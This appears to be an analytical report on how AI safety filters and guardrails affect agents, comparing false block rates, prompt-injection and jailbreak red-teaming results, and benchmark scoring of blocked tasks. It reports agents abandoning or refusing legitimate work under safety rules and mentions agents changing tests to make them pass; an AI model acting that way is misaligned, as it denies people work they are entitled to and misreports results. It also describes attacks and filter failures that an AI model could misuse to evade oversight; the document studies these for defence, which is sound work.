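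The red-teaming results favor the new design, but the counts are tiny. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the systems guarded different Claude models and the bounty rules and questions changed.

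Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the final version or for the two-stage version without a probe. Experts outside the program later found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. Red-teaming results therefore depend on who the testers are and how hard they try, as well as on the filter.

The final version's 0.05% block rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a filter normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Nobody labeled that traffic as harmful or harmless, so the figure may include correct blocks, and the false block rate could be lower. A rate of 0.05% meets the one-in-2,000 target worked out earlier for 100-check tasks, so the redesigned classifier would be good enough for long agent runs if the average applies to the agent's work.

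### One average, very different subjects

It may not apply at all. Sharma and colleagues measured the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on four kinds of material:

| Material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam covering school and university subjects | 1.50% falsely blocked |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat users | 3.4% blocked, beyond what the model refused |
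| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% falsely blocked |

The classifiers and thresholds are the same in every row, but the false block rate is 17 times as high for the graduate-level questions as for the MMLU questions. An agent working through ten separate GPQA-style questions would get all ten past the filter only about 5% of the time, compared with 86% for an agent working through ten MMLU questions. Both agents could be running behind a filter whose published impact is 0.38 points.

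Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's limited understanding of advanced chemistry. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at a fixed level of robustness, the larger ones generally made fewer false blocks on both exams. The low-compute probe in the redesign may have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, tested alone, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Filters with the same average refusal rate can therefore block a chemist's agent at quite different rates.

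### Llama Guard and the cloud services

Developers who don't have Anthropic's classifiers can use Llama Guard, a family of open classifiers from Meta. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the first three generations, all fine-tuned from Meta's Llama language models. Llama Guard 2, for example, labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and names the categories of harm involved. Because the models are open, developers can retrain them and change what they check. Aegis-Guard, a filter derived from the original Llama Guard, has a "defensive" and a "permissive" version.

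Meta reports an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3, according to Digital Applied (2026). Zheng and colleagues measured lower F1 scores on agents' tool calls. When the user's request was openly malicious, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.823, higher than the 0.752 of StepGuard, the filter Zheng and colleagues built. On the prompt-injection set, where the user's request is innocent and planted text misdirects the agent, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.261.

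The scores imply that about 29% of the calls in the prompt-injection set were unsafe. Given Llama Guard 3's accuracy of 73.0%, it caught only about one unsafe call in six and falsely flagged about 4% of the safe ones. That false positive rate was the same as on Meta's benchmark, but its miss rate was far higher. A developer who checked only for false blocks before installing it would not notice the higher miss rate. Even a 4% false positive rate is high for an agent, because a long task involves many calls and each one could be falsely blocked.

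The large cloud companies sell filters as services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says its Bedrock Guardrails checks user inputs and model responses against policies the customer sets. Customers can also use it with other companies' models by sending the text to an API. AWS advertises that it blocks "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content, but that maximum means little without knowing how much harmless content it blocks at the same setting.

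Bedrock's main setting is filter strength, and its labels are easy to misread. LOW blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while HIGH also blocks content classified as harmful with low confidence. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* recommends starting at HIGH and measuring false positives on a sample of the expected traffic. For an agent, that sample should include logs, code and tool calls, because most of what the filter checks won't be user questions.

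Google's Model Armor can also run as an external check. *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails*, a piece of documentation for LiteLLM, software that routes requests to AI models, lists it among the filters that developers can call through an API. Used this way, Model Armor and Bedrock Guardrails check only the text they receive, so they can check an agent's tool calls only if the developer's software sends them those calls. Microsoft's Agent 365, which LiteLLM also supports, instead receives every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It returns "allow" or "block" before each call runs.

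Azure AI Content Safety is Microsoft's counterpart to the Amazon and Google services. On Foundry, customers choose a filter's severity setting and whether to scan tool calls.

Independent comparisons found large differences between these products. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scored filters separately on 27 rules. Llama Guard 2's scores ranged from 0 to 1 and Bedrock's from 0 to 0.94, while Azure's never rose above 0.02. A developer who switches vendors therefore can't assume that the new filter will react to the same requests.

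Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, compared the filters of several AI platforms. Output filters had few false positives, which Unit 42 attributed largely to the models' training. A well-trained model refuses harmful requests and gives clean answers to harmless ones, so its output filter has little to flag. When models did give harmful answers, the filters didn't reliably catch them. An output filter's low false positive rate may therefore change if a company uses the filter with a different model.

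### StepGuard's 575 mistakes

Most tests report how often a filter is wrong but not why. Zheng and colleagues assigned each of the 575 mistakes that StepGuard made on five static test sets to one main cause. Of these mistakes, 307 were false blocks and 268 were misses. StepGuard is a small language model that judges an agent's proposed tool call from the user's request and the run so far, and it can also audit a finished run.

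| False blocks | Count | Misses | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign use of a sensitive tool | 134 | Malicious intent not recognized | 53 |
| Suspicious context that the agent handled safely | 79 | Tool's function misunderstood, or malicious tool use | 47 |
| Poor workflow mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | Authorization or privacy violation | 47 |
| Authorized external action | 10 | Risk building up over several steps | 47 |
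| Broad but authorized scope | 5 | Prompt injection that depends on context | 44 |
| Other | 15 | Harmful misinformation or content | 18 |
| | | Other | 12 |

Sensitive tools and suspicious context account for 69% of the false blocks. Both would come up in the earlier login repair, because restarting a live service involves a sensitive tool and the error logs may contain an attacker's malformed requests, which the agent only reads. These causes tend to recur within a task, so false blocks from a filter like StepGuard would probably cluster in jobs involving credentials, payments or production systems. Another 64 false blocks were unrelated to safety because StepGuard had treated inefficient planning or irrelevant steps as violations.

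The misses are spread more evenly, and many are in cases where the filter has to connect several facts. In one case, an agent submitted coursework under another person's identity. StepGuard detected no injected instructions, leaked data or damage to a system, and labeled the run safe. Some misses may be easier to fix. Adding 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to the training data raised F1 by 7.8 points on the malicious-request set and lowered it by only 0.2 points on the prompt-injection set.

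Three of the five test sets contain whole runs rather than individual steps. The sets' sizes and StepGuard's accuracy on them imply that roughly three-quarters of the mistakes counted here came from those three. A wrong verdict on a finished run wouldn't have interrupted anything, so false blocks that do interrupt an agent could have a different mix of causes.

Retraining also reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. After its first stage of training, StepGuard wrongly flagged 30.7% of safe examples and missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. Further training designed to balance the errors lowered the first figure to 21.6% but raised the second to 13.6%. An agent's owner who received this as a routine update would see fewer interruptions and might not notice that the filter now missed about 50% more harmful actions.

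### Where a static test stops

A static test ends when the filter returns its result, so it doesn't measure what the agent does next. A blocked agent may find a safer command, repeat the blocked one, give up, or report success on a job it never finished. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using StepGuard in practice requires a policy for revising blocked actions, and a score on labeled examples can't help developers choose one. Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype only as a chatbot with preset questions and left open whether it would be robust in other settings.

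Filters with similar scores on static tests can also differ greatly in how well they protect a running agent. StepGuard judged individual steps with 84.8% accuracy, and TS-Guard, another filter for tool calls, with 84.0%. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same agent with each filter, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time with StepGuard and 6.2% of the time with TS-Guard.

The software around the filter can also fail. During the 2025 red-teaming, the classifier correctly flagged harmful text, but a deployment fault still delivered up to 128 tokens after each flag, so one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Testing only the classifier's verdicts would have missed this fault.

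A developer who wants to change filters can run the new one over recorded runs from the old setup to get a reasonable estimate of how many runs it would interrupt at least once. This works because the agent would have seen the same inputs under either filter up to the new filter's first block. After that point, the recording shows what the agent did when nothing stopped it, so it can't be used to predict what the agent would do after being blocked.

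## Controlled experiments: one agent, different filters

Researchers have to let an agent run to learn what it does after a filter blocks it. In a controlled experiment, they give one agent the same tasks with different filters, or with none, so that any difference larger than chance comes from the filter. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, on household robots, office tools, desktop software, customer service, medical records and coding. Some filters greatly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, while others seem not to have reduced it at all.

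### One classifier in two positions

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* has the most systematic comparison. Its agents are household robots in a 3D simulator, and a language model turns each instruction into a sequence of small actions for the robot to carry out. The team used 300 safe tasks and 300 harmful instructions, such as starting a fire, and disguised the harmful ones with five kinds of jailbreak. An attack counted as successful only if the harm happened in the simulator, so the last column of the table shows how often attacks still caused harm. The planning model in the table is DeepSeek-V3.2.

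| Filter and position | Safe tasks falsely blocked | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | n/a | 61.87% | 41.91% |
| Llama Guard 3, before planning | 2.68% | 59.20% | 17.69% |
| EMBGuard, after planning | 26.76% | 45.15% | 18.21% |
| EMBGuard, after planning, with camera image | 18.12% | 50.67% | 27.27% |
| RoboSafe, before each action | 74.92% | 20.74% | 15.07% |

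EMBGuard is a classifier built for robots, while RoboSafe has a language model reason about every action before the robot performs it. Llama Guard checked the instruction at what the team calls the perception stage. It prevented more than half of the harm, and the robot completed about eight fewer tasks out of 300. The team gives no confidence intervals, and a drop that small could partly be chance.

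The team also ran Llama Guard on the finished plan instead of the instruction. False blocks rose from 2.68% to 18.39%, and slightly more attacks caused harm (20.17%). When GPT-4o did the planning, filtering the plan reduced completion from 64.77% without a filter to 53.00%. The team attributes this to low-level actions sounding riskier out of context. For example, "pick up the knife" may seem harmful even when the request was to slice a tomato.

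The best position for the filter also depends on the attack. When attackers reworded a harmful request in innocent language, 19.73% of attempts caused harm with Llama Guard before planning, but only 14.77% with it after planning, presumably because the plan contains the harmful steps that the wording hid. Against RoboPAIR, where a language model keeps rewriting the request until the planner accepts it, 9.70% of attempts caused harm with the filter before planning and 23.88% with it after. The average over the five attacks doesn't show these differences, so a company would need to know which attacks to expect before choosing a position.

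Delays varied even more than completion. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard and EMBGuard each added less than a second of checking per task, while RoboSafe added about 23 seconds. Safe tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe as without a filter, and 20.4 times as long when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner. Llama Guard after planning reduced the DeepSeek agent's average time by 9%, probably because blocked tasks end early, so total time can be a misleading measure of delay. Stopping early is useful against attacks. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard ended the attacks it caught after 2–6% of the time an unfiltered run would take when placed before planning, and after 30–88% when placed after planning.

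Changing the planning model also changed how well some filters worked. In MADRA, several language models debate whether an instruction is safe. With this filter, the harm rate was 13.41% for the GPT-4o agent and 24.60% for the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent, even though the DeepSeek agent was slightly safer without a filter. Some of the attacks adapt to the planner, which may explain part of the difference. A filter's results with one model may therefore not hold for another, which matters to companies that upgrade an agent's model but keep its filter.

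### Checking every tool call

The household attacks were all in the user's instruction, where an early check can catch them. Prompt injection arrives later, while the agent is working. The usual test for it is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles email, banking and travel bookings, and some of the data contains planted instructions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes LlamaFirewall, a well-known filter from 2025, as combining classifiers that detect injected text with language models that check whether the agent has become misaligned.

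Newer filters often judge the agent's proposed tool call instead of searching for prompt injections. Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard and three other filters on an agent running the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When a filter blocked a call, the agent received a message that asked it to reconsider but didn't include the filter's reasons. In the table, "attacks" is the percentage of prompt injections that succeeded, and "done" is the percentage of benign tasks completed. For AgentHarm, whose tasks are openly malicious requests such as fraud, the table gives a harm score instead.

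| Filter | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: done | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: done | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (a general model used as a filter) | 12.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 70.0 | 14.0 | 67.3 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 | 92.8 | 13.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 | 58.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 1.3 | 18.7 |
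| StepGuard | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 | 3.4 | 52.8 |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the filter. Looking only at this benchmark could give the impression that prompt injection is nearly solved.

AgentDyn, from 2026, is harder. Its tasks are longer, the agent has to change its plans as it goes, and some of the third-party instructions it reads are helpful, so a filter can't treat them all as hostile. On AgentDyn, StepGuard stopped only 56% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and completion fell by 6.6 percentage points. All the completion rates are consistent with a set of 60 tasks. If that is the size, the loss was about four tasks.

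The trade-offs were worst on AgentHarm. StepGuard cut the harm score by 85% but lowered task completion by 18 points, and ShieldAgent made the agent nearly useless. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that no filter did clearly well on this benchmark. Their headline result, a 77.3% reduction in successful attacks with a 2.8-point loss in completion, is an average over AgentDojo and AgentDyn that excludes AgentHarm.

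They also ran the agent with two versions of StepGuard that differed only in the last stage of training. On labeled examples, the version trained to balance its errors had a false block rate about three points lower and a miss rate about two points higher. With that version, the agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks instead of 85.3%, and 66.7% of AgentDyn tasks instead of 60.0%. The attack success rate rose by 0.3 points on each. The gains in task completion were larger than the drop in false blocks on labeled examples, which is plausible when each task involves several checks.

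StepGuard added fairly little time, taking 0.6 seconds per call on AgentDojo, or about 7% of the total time per task.

### When the filter misses what the agent misses

*OSGuard* describes a much less successful filter. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a desktop computer, received 45 harmless instructions in an environment where the easiest way to finish could do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. Clearing the entire browser history would technically do this, but it would also delete history from other sites that should stay.

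Without a filter, the agent finished 28 of the 45 tasks safely and did some damage while finishing the other 17. The team then added a filter that used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to check each action before it ran. The agent again finished 28 safely, did damage in 15, and stopped in two after the filter rejected three proposed actions in a row. Only three outcomes changed. The filter turned one damaging run into a safe one, halted another damaging run, and halted a run that had been safe without it. With numbers this small, we can't tell whether the filter made a difference.

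Tested on its own, the same filter correctly labeled 79.9% of the benchmark's test actions, including every action from ordinary desktop tasks, but only 50% of actions from the altered tasks. Clicking "clear history" looks harmless unless the filter detects whose entries will be deleted, and the agent had missed this too. A filter adds little when it misses the same facts as the agent, even if it scores well on ordinary actions.

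### Rules in ordinary code

Hong and colleagues tested filters they call symbolic guardrails, which are mostly simple checks in program code rather than classifiers. For instance, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. If the ticket isn't theirs, the code rejects the call and returns an error message stating which rule the agent broke.

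Hong and colleagues reviewed the policies for three benchmarks and judged that 93 of 126 requirements (74%) were precise enough for code to enforce, nearly all of them with simple checks. The rest require interpretation. Under one of them, for example, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and it's hard to write code that recognizes every way of asking.

They then ran agents with and without the checks. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference in task completion at least as large as the one observed if the checks had no effect.

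| Benchmark and agent | Tasks | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Completion without checks | Completion with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline service), GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-bench (airline service), GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench (in-car assistant), GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records), GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

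Completion rose in all four comparisons, although the difference on τ²-bench could be due to chance. The medical records result is also weaker than it looks. In a third version of that experiment, the agent had no checks and wrote its own requests to the records system using two generic tools. It completed 64% of tasks, which isn't statistically different from the 67% it completed with checks (p = 0.27). The checks may mostly have made up for what the agent lost when Hong and colleagues replaced the two generic tools with eight specific ones.

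With the checks on, the share of runs that broke a rule was zero everywhere, but this follows from how Hong and colleagues defined a violation. They counted one whenever a check would have rejected the agent's call, and with the checks on, the code rejects every such call. The zero also excludes harm from breaking rules that code can't enforce. CAR-bench offers somewhat more independent evidence because it has its own policy score, which a language model partly judges. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

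Changes to the agent's tools also complicate the results. On τ²-bench, six of the 16 tools had to require extra information, such as the customer's ID, so that the code had something to verify. Having to supply an ID may itself make an agent more careful. CAR-bench required no such changes, so its 13-point gain is the best evidence that rejecting bad calls can increase completion.

A rejection can help because breaking a rule on these benchmarks often means failing the task. Some of the airline customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, and an agent that grants one fails. If the code rejects the refund, the agent gets another chance. Hong and colleagues read the runs and saw agents use the error messages to find a permitted alternative, which the researchers offer only as a possible explanation.

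### What agents do after a block

In most of the household configurations, a block ends the task, so completion falls roughly in line with the false block rate, as in the earlier arithmetic.

RoboSafe can instead suggest a corrective action and let the robot continue. With GPT-4o as the planner, it interrupted 273 of the 300 safe tasks, and the robot completed 34 of the 300. Even if all 27 uninterrupted tasks succeeded, at least seven of the interrupted ones did too, and at most 34 did, so the recovery rate was between 3% and 12%. The corrective suggestions therefore did little to make up for a filter that interrupted nearly every safe task.

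Recovery also makes the published rates harder to interpret. RoboGuard, another of the household filters, rejects a dangerous plan and asks for a new one. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it reportedly let 92.67% of attacks through without intervening, but harm fell by 18 points, from 41.91% to 23.70%. Intervening in about 7% of runs can't prevent harm in 18% of them. Presumably the team counted a run as passed if RoboGuard rejected the first plan and approved a later one. In that case, RoboGuard's false block rate of 3.34% probably leaves out safe tasks that it interrupted and then allowed. Those interruptions would still cause delays, and safe tasks did take 15 times as long with RoboGuard.

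StepGuard's results suggest that recovery can work much better than this. Its scores on recorded tool calls from AgentDojo imply that it falsely flags 5–6% of safe calls. With about four calls per task, it should interrupt roughly a fifth of benign tasks if the errors are independent. If every interruption had ended the task, completion would have dropped from 89.7% to about 71%, but it was 90.7% with StepGuard. Either the agent recovered from nearly all of the false blocks, or there were fewer of them than the scores imply. There may have been fewer because the recorded calls include runs under attack, where even safe calls look more suspicious.

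An agent may also give up on work it could still do. *AgentGuard* has the best data on this, although its safeguard isn't strictly a filter. The safeguard adds written rules to the agent's instructions and never intercepts a tool call, so the wrongful refusals in the data came from the model itself. Under one rule, if a test fails because of a bug, the agent should fix the bug rather than change the test to make it pass, unless the task calls for changing the test.

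The team ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 coding tasks. Each task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request, a reference to a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, among otherwise legitimate steps. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for the change.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules | Change in percentage points |
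|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsafe or otherwise improper actions | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| Legitimate work abandoned or refused | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (12.7 to 26.7) |
| Everything done correctly and safely | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |

Three reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them. They found that the rules made the agent safer in 129 runs, and in 100 of those it lost none of the legitimate work. It lost some legitimate work in 55 runs, including the other 29 where it became safer. They found that the rules made behavior less safe in only seven runs. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgments. But they agreed closely with one another, and the difference in improper actions is too large to dismiss.

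In the login repair, this failure might begin when a rule stops the agent from skipping a verification check. The agent should then leave the deployment to the engineer but still write up the cause of the fault. If it abandons the whole job, it has been safe, but the engineer loses a report that the agent could have written without any risk. The team considers this the main remaining problem, and it probably applies to filters too, since an agent that receives a block message can also decide to stop.

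### Whether safety has to cost completed work

Some of these results look like a simple trade-off between task completion and safety. Retraining StepGuard let through more tasks and slightly more attacks. Showing EMBGuard the camera image raised completion by 5.5 points and harm by 9. In both cases the filter mainly became more permissive, so both rates rose.

Besides making its filter stricter or looser, a company can change what the filter checks. Running Llama Guard on the instruction instead of the plan reduced both false blocks and average harm, with no change to the classifier. The code checks on CAR-bench prevented violations and increased completion, partly because they had exact information (what the tool was about to do, and to what) that a classifier would have to infer. I expect code checks to work best where operators can state the rules precisely, as with refunds and bookings,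 and worst where harm depends on intent, as on AgentHarm.

Recovery after a block is harder to judge, because none of these teams used the same filter to compare ending the task at a block with letting the agent try again. Hong and colleagues gave the agent reasons for each rejection, Zheng and colleagues withheld them, and the *OSGuard* filter gave a short explanation. The filters, agents and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed. A developer could compare stopping with retrying on an existing agent, without building a new filter.

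The size of the trade-off also depends on what counts as a completed task. Counting all completed tasks, even if they caused damage, the desktop agent in *OSGuard* finished all 45 without a filter and 43 with one. The filter did not reduce the number of tasks completed safely. Similarly, the agent in *AgentGuard* did all the legitimate work somewhat less often with the rules, though that drop could be chance, while the share of runs in which it did everything correctly and safely rose by 13 percentage points.

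Most of these teams tested safeguards they built themselves. Hong and colleagues even wrote their checks for the same policies they used to count violations. The household team tested filters from other groups and reported the harshest result. RoboSafe, the best filter at preventing harm, blocked 91% of safe tasks when GPT-4o did the planning. StepGuard or the code checks might also look worse in independent tests.

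The tasks were also simulated and often short. Zheng and colleagues note that they didn't test longer workflows or attackers who adapt to the filter. At StepGuard's estimated false block rate of about 5.5% per call, a repair job with 50 calls would have nearly three false blocks on average. Even if the agent recovered from 90% of them, about a quarter of such jobs would fail because of the filter.

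## Independent benchmark runs with the live filter switched on

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, several independent organizations ran it on the benchmarks they use for every new model. They couldn't turn off its filters, so they were also testing a commercial filter on tasks that neither Anthropic nor the filter's designers had chosen. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation did not take part because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the secret questions in the foundation's abstract reasoning tests.

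### Three ways to score a blocked task

Each evaluator had to decide how to handle tasks the filter blocked. They could count a blocked task as failed, accept an answer from the fallback model (Opus 4.8), or leave the task out and score only "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 did entirely by itself.

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten tasks, and the filter blocks four of them. The main model finishes five of the other six. The fallback model takes over the four blocked tasks and finishes two. The evaluator also runs the fallback model alone on all ten tasks, with no blocking. It finishes four of the six tasks the filter had allowed and the same two of the four blocked tasks.

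| Scoring rule | Main model behind its filter | Fallback model by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocked tasks as failed | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Accept the fallback model's answers | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Score only untouched tasks | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The main model scores from 50% to 83% on the same runs, depending on which of three scoring rules is used. It ranks below the fallback model under one rule and above it under the other two.

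Which rule to use depends on what we want to know. Counting blocks as failures estimates how much work a developer gets done without a fallback, which is the default on Anthropic's API. Accepting the fallback model's answers estimates what people get when fallback is on, as it is in Anthropic's own apps. Scoring only the tasks that the filter didn't block is best for comparing models on the work it allows, if every model is scored on the same tasks. None of these rules measures how the main model would have done on the blocked tasks. Measuring that takes a run with fewer filters, such as one on Mythos 5.

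Evaluators often run the benchmark once with fallback on, then mark every task the fallback model helped with as failed. This gives the same result as a run without fallback when the task is a single exam question, but it may be too harsh on an agent, which might have retried and got past the block if it had no fallback model.

An evaluator can also adopt one of these rules by accident. Inspect, a widely used evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a block as ordinary output by default. The agent then stops, or retries if the evaluator has allowed that, and the task usually scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that nobody can distinguish this zero from a genuine failure. An evaluator can instead set Inspect to report an error at each block, or can turn on fallback. With fallback on, Inspect records which model produced each response and counts the fallbacks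 in each task.

When fallback is on and another model answers a blocked request, Anthropic's API doesn't report the block's category. Fallback also works only through Anthropic's own API. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning. Two evaluators with identical settings could therefore publish scores with and without fallback if one used Anthropic's API and the other used one of these clouds.

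Claude Code automatically switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### Vals AI's two sets of scores

Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran Fable 5 with fallback because the API refused many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that this mainly affected three exam-style benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Vals AI also published scores that counted every block as a failure.

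The difference was greatest on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) with blocked questions falling back to Opus 4.8, and 55.56% (94th place) when blocks counted as failures. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference, so the filter blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. It blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions the filter didn't block was therefore at least 89%.

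Fable 5 was still very good at graduate-level science when the filter let it answer. Users whose blocked questions fell back to Opus 4.8 lost few answers, because it got at least 85% of those questions right, while users without fallback lost about 40% of answers. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers had a similar problem with GPQA's chemistry questions.

The overall Vals Index hardly changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% when blocks counted as failures. But the filter makes a large difference for an agent that works in a laboratory, which a developer who looked only at the index could reasonably miss.

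In September, Vals AI repeated the exercise with the next version, Fable 5.1, using both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the score on untouched tasks as well, which is shown in the last column.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Fallback accepted | Blocks as failures | Untouched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
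| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, the two published scores correspond to 227 and 211 completed tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore completed 211 of the 244 tasks it did alone, and 16 of the other 23 with a fallback model's help. On SRE Bench, it completed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone and 32 of the 195 it did with help.

The SRE Bench result is 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on the scoring rule. The 42% is the hardest to interpret because it covers only about a quarter of the benchmark. Runs that switched to a fallback model succeeded 16% of the time. This low rate may be because the fallback models are weaker, the mid-task handover hurt performance, or the filter blocked the harder tasks, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

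The effect on Terminal-Bench is much smaller, at six points, but other choices in how to run the test can matter as much. Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, also tested Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with fallback on and reported 91.4% on the same benchmark, six points above the Vals AI score under the same rule. Comparing 91.4% with Vals AI's 79.03% would make it seem that blocks lower the score by 12 points, but about half of that difference is unrelated to how either evaluator scored blocks.

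The filter also blocked a few legal tasks, which have no obvious connection with biology or hacking. Counting these as failures lowered the score on Legal Research Bench from 55.29% to 54.33%. On a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, the score fell from 6.67% to 5.83%, which would be one task in 120.

### Fallback rates with different denominators

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and accepted Opus 4.8's answers when Fable 5 fell back to it. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, compared with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of the tasks with fallback were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which tests agents on real-world work tasks. We would therefore expect a higher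 overall rate from an index that contains more science than ordinary use does.

Artificial Analysis published only combined scores, but we can estimate how much the fallback model contributed. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 scored about 46%. If Opus 4.8 also got 46% of the blocked questions right, it contributed about four of Fable 5's 53 points. Fable 5 would then have scored about 49% if blocked questions had counted as failures, still ahead of Opus 4.8. It would have lost that lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered more than three-quarters of the blocked questions correctly, which seems unlikely on an exam this hard.

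For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens across the index. The earlier 8% was measured in a different unit, so the two figures don't show that blocks halved. An agent's task can use many times more tokens than an exam question, so even many blocks on exam questions barely affect the share of tokens, while one block early in a long agent run could affect it a lot.

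The published results from Agents' Last Exam have a different problem, which is that they are inconsistent with each other. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work, based largely on projects that professionals had already completed. The agent works on a virtual machine with the software used in that field, and a program checks the files it produces.

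The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and searched the logs for switches to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of untouched tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks, where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, and 22.0% on all tasks combined. If $d$ is the share of tasks that the filter diverted, the combined score should be

$$22.8\,(1-d) + 17.6\,d = 22.0$$

which gives $d$ = 0.8/5.2, or about 15%. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. At 35%, the combined score would have been 21.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the mismatch, since it could only move the implied share between about 13% and 17%.

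Either one of the figures is wrong or the 35% counts something else, such as every task with a flag, including some the evaluators still scored as untouched. I'd use 15% with these pass rates and wouldn't quote 35% as the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 took over.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 23.8% of what appear to be the same undiverted tasks and 24.0% of all tasks, so the diverted tasks were about as easy for it as the rest. If that was also true for Fable 5, it would have passed about 23% of the diverted tasks without the filter, and the blocks lowered its combined score by only about one point. That loss accounts for part of the two-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

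A few blocked tasks can change a close ranking. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those count as zeros, Fable 5's average drops to 90.3. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those 26 tasks as on the others, its average would stay at about 92 and it would take the lead.

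### Blocks that arrive after the work has begun

LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks 10,552 times and published the results on the model's release day. The runs covered biological data analysis, drug development and biosecurity. LatchBio calls every stopped run a refusal and attributes these refusals broadly to Anthropic's safeguards, so some could have come from the model itself rather than the filter.

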